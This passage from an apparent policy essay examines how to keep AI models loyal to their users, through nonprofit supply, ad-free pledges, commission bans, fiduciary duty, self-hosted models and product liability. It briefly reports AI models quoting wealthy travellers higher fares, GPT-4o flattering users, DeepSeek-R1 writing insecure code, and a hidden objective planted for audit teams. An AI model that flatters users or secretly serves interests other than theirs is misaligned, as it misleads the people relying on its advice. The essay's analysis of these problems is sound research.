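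These methods all identify the model without testing what it optimises for. The model that charged wealthy travellers more for the cheapest flight would pass every one of them, because the certified weights would be running. The fingerprint just lets a customer apply an assessor's findings to the assistant they are using, so it is only as useful as those findings. If the assessor looked for catastrophic risks and never compared the prices given to wealthy and other travellers, the customer still doesn't know whose interests the model serves, even with proof of which model is answering.

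## Other ways to supply an assistant

Users who cannot check an adviser's loyalty may do better with a supplier that has little to gain from disloyalty. Medicine has long worked this way. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), Kenneth Arrow observed that patients expect a doctor's advice about further treatment to be free of self-interest, though they don't expect this of a salesman. For-profit hospitals had only about 3% of American hospital beds in 1958. Arrow suggested that doctors and hospitals avoid appearing to maximise profit to reassure patients, who cannot fully inspect the care they buy.

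In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why customers who cannot judge a service have a reason to prefer a nonprofit provider. A nonprofit may make a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control it. If a nursing home saves $1 million by cutting its night staff, an owner can keep the money, while a nonprofit's managers have to spend it within the organisation and so have less reason to make the cut.

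*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) objects that a nonprofit's managers also gain from poor quality, because it takes less effort. An untrustworthy provider can adopt the nonprofit form as easily as an honest one, so customers may learn very little from the form.

### Evidence from nursing homes

Nursing homes are a good test of this dispute, since many residents are too frail or confused to judge their care or to leave. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes a review of 82 studies. In 40 of them, nonprofit homes did better on every statistically significant measure of quality, while for-profit homes did so in only three. Nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff and 9% fewer pressure ulcers. Differences in inspection failures and in the use of physical restraints could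 have been due to chance.

Nonprofit nursing homes could have better results simply because healthier people choose them. To account for this, Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) used patients' distance from nonprofit homes, since people tend to pick a home nearby and living closer to a nonprofit presumably has little to do with how ill someone is. After this adjustment, patients who had come from hospital still recovered more movement in nonprofit homes and went back to hospital less often within 30 days.

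*Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* cites research in which for-profit homes gave worse care to residents who had dementia or no living relatives. Hansmann's theory predicts this, because nobody checks on those residents.

Rahja, Davies and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern among 205,079 residents of Australian care homes in *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*. First-year mortality was 13% higher in for-profit than in nonprofit homes in cities and 17% higher in the inner regions around them, but no higher in remote areas. Emergency visits did not differ significantly anywhere. Government homes have no shareholders either, yet in the inner regions their residents' mortality was 20% higher than in nonprofit homes, so the lack of a profit motive cannot fully explain the nonprofits'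 lower mortality. Nonprofits also get donations and tax breaks, which help to pay for nurses.

On balance the evidence supports Hansmann, though the effect is modest. The benefits may also spread to for-profit homes. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) found that for-profit homes were better where nonprofits had more of the market, perhaps because customers who could not judge quality had gone to the nonprofits, leaving the for-profit homes with customers who could.

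The large AI developers offer little of this protection. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, but since October 2025 its business has been a company with outside investors. A nonprofit foundation controls that company and owns about a quarter of it. The company sells the advertising in ChatGPT. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) counts Anthropic among nonprofit enterprises, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects, but this legal structure does not stop it from paying shareholders a dividend.

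### Payment by users only

A for-profit company can still remove one conflict of interest by refusing advertising. In February 2026, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep its assistant free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users did not ask for. It gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising can look for the most likely cause, while one with advertising has an incentive to look for a chance to sell the user something. Even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for holding people's attention, although the most useful conversation may be a short one.

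The company's accounts are consistent with the promise so far. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising product in the filing, only metered use and subscriptions.

However, both kinds of payment create their own temptations. According to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026), usage fees brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Customers who pay these fees are charged by how much work the model does, so they face the same problem as a motorist whose mechanic charges by the hour. Suppose an agent could finish a job for $3 but checks everything twice and runs up a bill of $4.50. The customer can see the charge but can't tell whether the extra checking was overtreatment.

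The usage count on a bill may also be wrong. Providers usually bill by the token, and a model can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), Velasco and colleagues showed that a provider could report a split with more tokens than the one the model produced, and proposed charging by the character instead.

A flat subscription creates the opposite incentive. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 300 questions, and a careful answer costs the provider 5 cents while a hasty one costs 1 cent. Careful answers would cost $15 and hasty ones $3, so undertreating the subscriber would save the provider $12, unless the subscriber noticed and cancelled. Arrow described the same pattern in medicine, where plans that collected a fixed payment in advance had the strongest incentive to keep the cost of care down.

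These are smaller worries than a hidden sponsor, since neither gives the provider a reason to prefer one airline or one drug. But there is no direct evidence that assistants without advertising give better advice. ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, when OpenAI's training made GPT-4o flatter its users, and the models that recommended expensive flights to wealthier users did so without anyone paying for those recommendations.

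The promise may not last either. Anthropic says it may "revisit this approach" and commits only to being open about its reasons. Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* notes that Netflix, Snap and OpenAI all resisted advertising before accepting it. It puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments at about $895 billion, some of which run to 2045. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

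Public shareholders could not force the change. According to Anthropic's filing, a trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the board, and a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But if money ran short, the founders could decide to make the change without any vote.

A conflict of interest could also arise without anything that looks like an ad. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish. It says the user must initiate any dealings with other companies, but its pledge does not expressly rule out taking a commission when the user buys.

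### Separating advice from sales

Britain has tried banning commissions. Before 2013, a company that sold investments usually paid the adviser who recommended them. On a £50,000 investment, an adviser might have earned £1,500 from one fund and nothing from a cheaper one that tracked the stock market. Since 31 December 2012, advisers on retail investments have had to agree a charge with the client instead, and fund companies may not pay them for new recommendations. The regulator also raised the qualifications advisers needed.

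Recommendations changed as expected after the reform. In a 2014 review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of those that had paid little or nothing rose. Cheap tracker funds were becoming popular in other countries too, so the ban may not explain the whole change.

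It is less clear whether the advice improved. In 2017 the FCA published a review of 1,142 pieces of advice and judged 93.1% of them suitable. The review had no matching sample from before the ban, and the reviewers relied on files kept by the advisers. A suitable investment can also cost more than an equally good alternative.

The ban made it harder for people with small savings to get advice. Commission had let them get it without being billed. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the FCA and the Treasury published in 2016, reported that people bought about two-thirds of retail investment products without advice, up from around 40% before the ban. It also cited a survey in which the share of advice firms asking for at least £100,000 to invest rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. Some of the change had other causes, such as the growth of online investing and the banks' withdrawal from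 advice after a series of scandals.

The ban also left other conflicts in place. Many advisers on workplace pensions were not paid by fund companies, but collected their fee only if the client gave up a guaranteed pension and moved the money elsewhere. When the FCA examined the advice given to members of the British Steel pension scheme, it found nearly half unsuitable. The FCA banned most fees of this kind in October 2020.

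A similar rule for AI assistants would have to cover more than commissions. A travel site could charge every airline the same fee, which would remove its reason to favour one of them, but it would still gain whenever its assistant persuaded a customer to travel. A bank's assistant could recommend the bank's own funds without anyone paying for the recommendation. But the loss of access to advice might be less severe than it was in Britain, because a human adviser has to charge hundreds of pounds to cover an afternoon's work, whereas a model can answer most questions for pennies.

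### A legal duty of loyalty

Some human advisers, including trustees, lawyers and American investment advisers, have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. They may not profit from their position unless the client gives informed consent.

The remedy suits credence goods unusually well because a client who sues a fiduciary for a secret profit only has to prove that the adviser made one, not that the advice was bad or caused a loss. In *Boardman v Phipps*, which Britain's highest court decided in 1966, a solicitor used information he obtained while acting for a family trust to buy shares for himself. He acted honestly, and the trust, which also held shares in the company, made money as well. He still had to hand over his profit, less an allowance for his work.

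There is some evidence that a fiduciary duty improves advice. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared American states whose courts imposed the duty on brokers who sell annuities, a retirement product, with states whose courts did not. Where the duty applied, the annuities that clients bought returned 0.25 percentage points more a year after adjusting for risk, or $250 on every $100,000.

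But somebody has to discover the conflict first. Schwab's robo-adviser was a registered investment adviser and owed its clients this duty while it kept their money in cash.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that online companies should owe a similar duty to the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of such companies already owe loyalty to their shareholders. If a company makes its money from advertising, the two loyalties conflict every day. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom because they must balance shareholders' interests with those of others, but that duty is weaker than a duty to put the user first.

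The Loyal Agents project, run by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, applies the idea to AI agents that shop and sign contracts for people. It works on the legal terms and technical standards such agents would need, and on tests of whether they work as promised. Consumer Reports is an American nonprofit that buys the products it tests and carries no outside advertising. It has its own assistant, AskCR, which answers from its ratings. Even Consumer Reports collects commissions from retailers when readers buy through its links, though it says the money supports its nonprofit work.

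American regulators came closest to a loyalty rule for algorithms in July 2023, when the SEC, the securities regulator, proposed rules for brokers and investment advisers. These firms would have had to examine any technology they used to guide investors' behaviour, and test it before use and periodically afterwards. If it put the firm's interests ahead of the client's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than just disclose it.

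The proposal would have covered learned preferences as well as written ones, because it applied to anything the software took into account, whatever its source. Firms objected that its definition of technology was broad enough to include an ordinary spreadsheet. The objection was reasonable, and a narrower rule might have survived. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Advisers and brokers still have their older duties, but these do not require this kind of testing.

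### Models that users run themselves

Someone who distrusts every supplier can run a model themselves. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and use. The user then writes the system prompt, so no operator can add instructions to it that favour a sponsor. The model does not change until the user replaces it, so a test from March is still valid in June if the prompt and settings are the same. Questions about a pension or a rash can stay on the user's computer.

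A model run on the user's own servers keeps everything that training put into its weights. The security company CrowdStrike showed this in November 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that it ran on its own servers. The model produced serious security flaws 19% of the time when asked for ordinary code, and 27% of the time when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. No hidden prompt was involved. CrowdStrike thought that the flaws might be an accidental result of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line.

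Owners can retrain a model, as the search company Perplexity did in early 2025 so that DeepSeek-R1 would answer political questions it had avoided. Perplexity knew which fault it wanted to remove, but a patient who has downloaded a health assistant doesn't know which fault to look for and can't judge its advice any better than they could judge ChatGPT's.

Three of the four audit teams confirmed the planted objective by searching the training data, which outsiders cannot do when only the weights are published. Swiss public universities released Apertus in September 2025 and published its training data and code as well as its weights, so an outsider could look for the source of a bias. Few users would ever do this, but one competent investigator could do it for all of them.

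The largest open models need more computing power than most households or small businesses own, so many people rent access from a hosting company and have to trust that it runs the model it advertises. A business with its own servers benefits most from open models. It can keep the same version, run paired tests whenever it likes and look inside the model, but it also has to repair faults itself.

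### Who pays for bad advice

The software enforced liability in the market experiments, but a real customer has to bring a claim.

Jake Moffatt did so against Air Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, he asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not give refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him.

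A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The chatbot's answer was a negligent misrepresentation, which is a false statement, made without reasonable care, that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

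The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a warning to any business that hopes to blame its software. The case was also easy because Moffatt had a screenshot, the airline's own policy showed that the answer was false, and the loss was the difference between two fares. A traveller whose assistant recommended an expensive flight without saying anything untrue would have none of these advantages.

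The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

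The directive covers only some losses.

| Loss | EU product liability | Misrepresentation, as in the Air Canada case |
|---|---|---|
| A patient suffers injury after an assistant tells him to wait | Covered, if the court treats the advice as a defect in the software | Possible, if he proves carelessness, reliance and harm |
| An agent deletes a user's family photographs | Covered | Only if the user relied on a false statement |
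| An agent corrupts a company's business records | Not covered | Only if the company relied on a false statement |
| A saver loses money on a poor investment, or a traveller overpays | Not covered | Only if the assistant said something false |

The directive excludes purely financial losses, so it does not cover poor financial advice. The saver has to use national contract and negligence law, or the rules for financial firms. A licensed investment firm must make sure its personal recommendations suit the client, whether a person or a program makes them. It is less clear what a saver could claim from the provider of a general chatbot if the provider has no such licence and tells users not to treat the chatbot's answers as financial advice. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but it abandoned the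 plan in 2025.

Even the patient's claim is uncertain. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise states that information is not a product. A health assistant differs from a newspaper because the software itself produces the advice for a particular person. A court could reasonably find it defective for that reason, but none has yet decided the question under the new rules.

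Free open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, so someone who downloads such a model to avoid a company's influence may have no company to sue.

### From the supplier's incentives to the model's behaviour

All of these arrangements change the incentives of people and organisations. A nonprofit's managers cannot keep the savings for themselves, and an adviser who may not accept commissions has no reason to pursue them. This solves most of the problem with a human adviser, because the person whose incentives have changed also gives the advice. But a well-intentioned supplier of an AI assistant still has to train those intentions into the model.

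Suppose a nonprofit offers a health assistant to paying members, takes no commissions and accepts a full duty of loyalty. If it trains the assistant on members' ratings, the assistant may still learn to reassure people who should be in hospital. If the nonprofit starts from a downloaded model, the assistant also inherits whatever that model had already learned. A court can order the nonprofit to compensate a patient, but the assistant keeps the fault until somebody finds it and manages to train it out.

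Incentives affect how hard a supplier looks for bias in its assistant's advice. A travel site that earns more from expensive tickets loses money if it finds and corrects a bias towards them, so it may prefer not to test for one. A site that earns the same from every ticket has no such reason to avoid testing.
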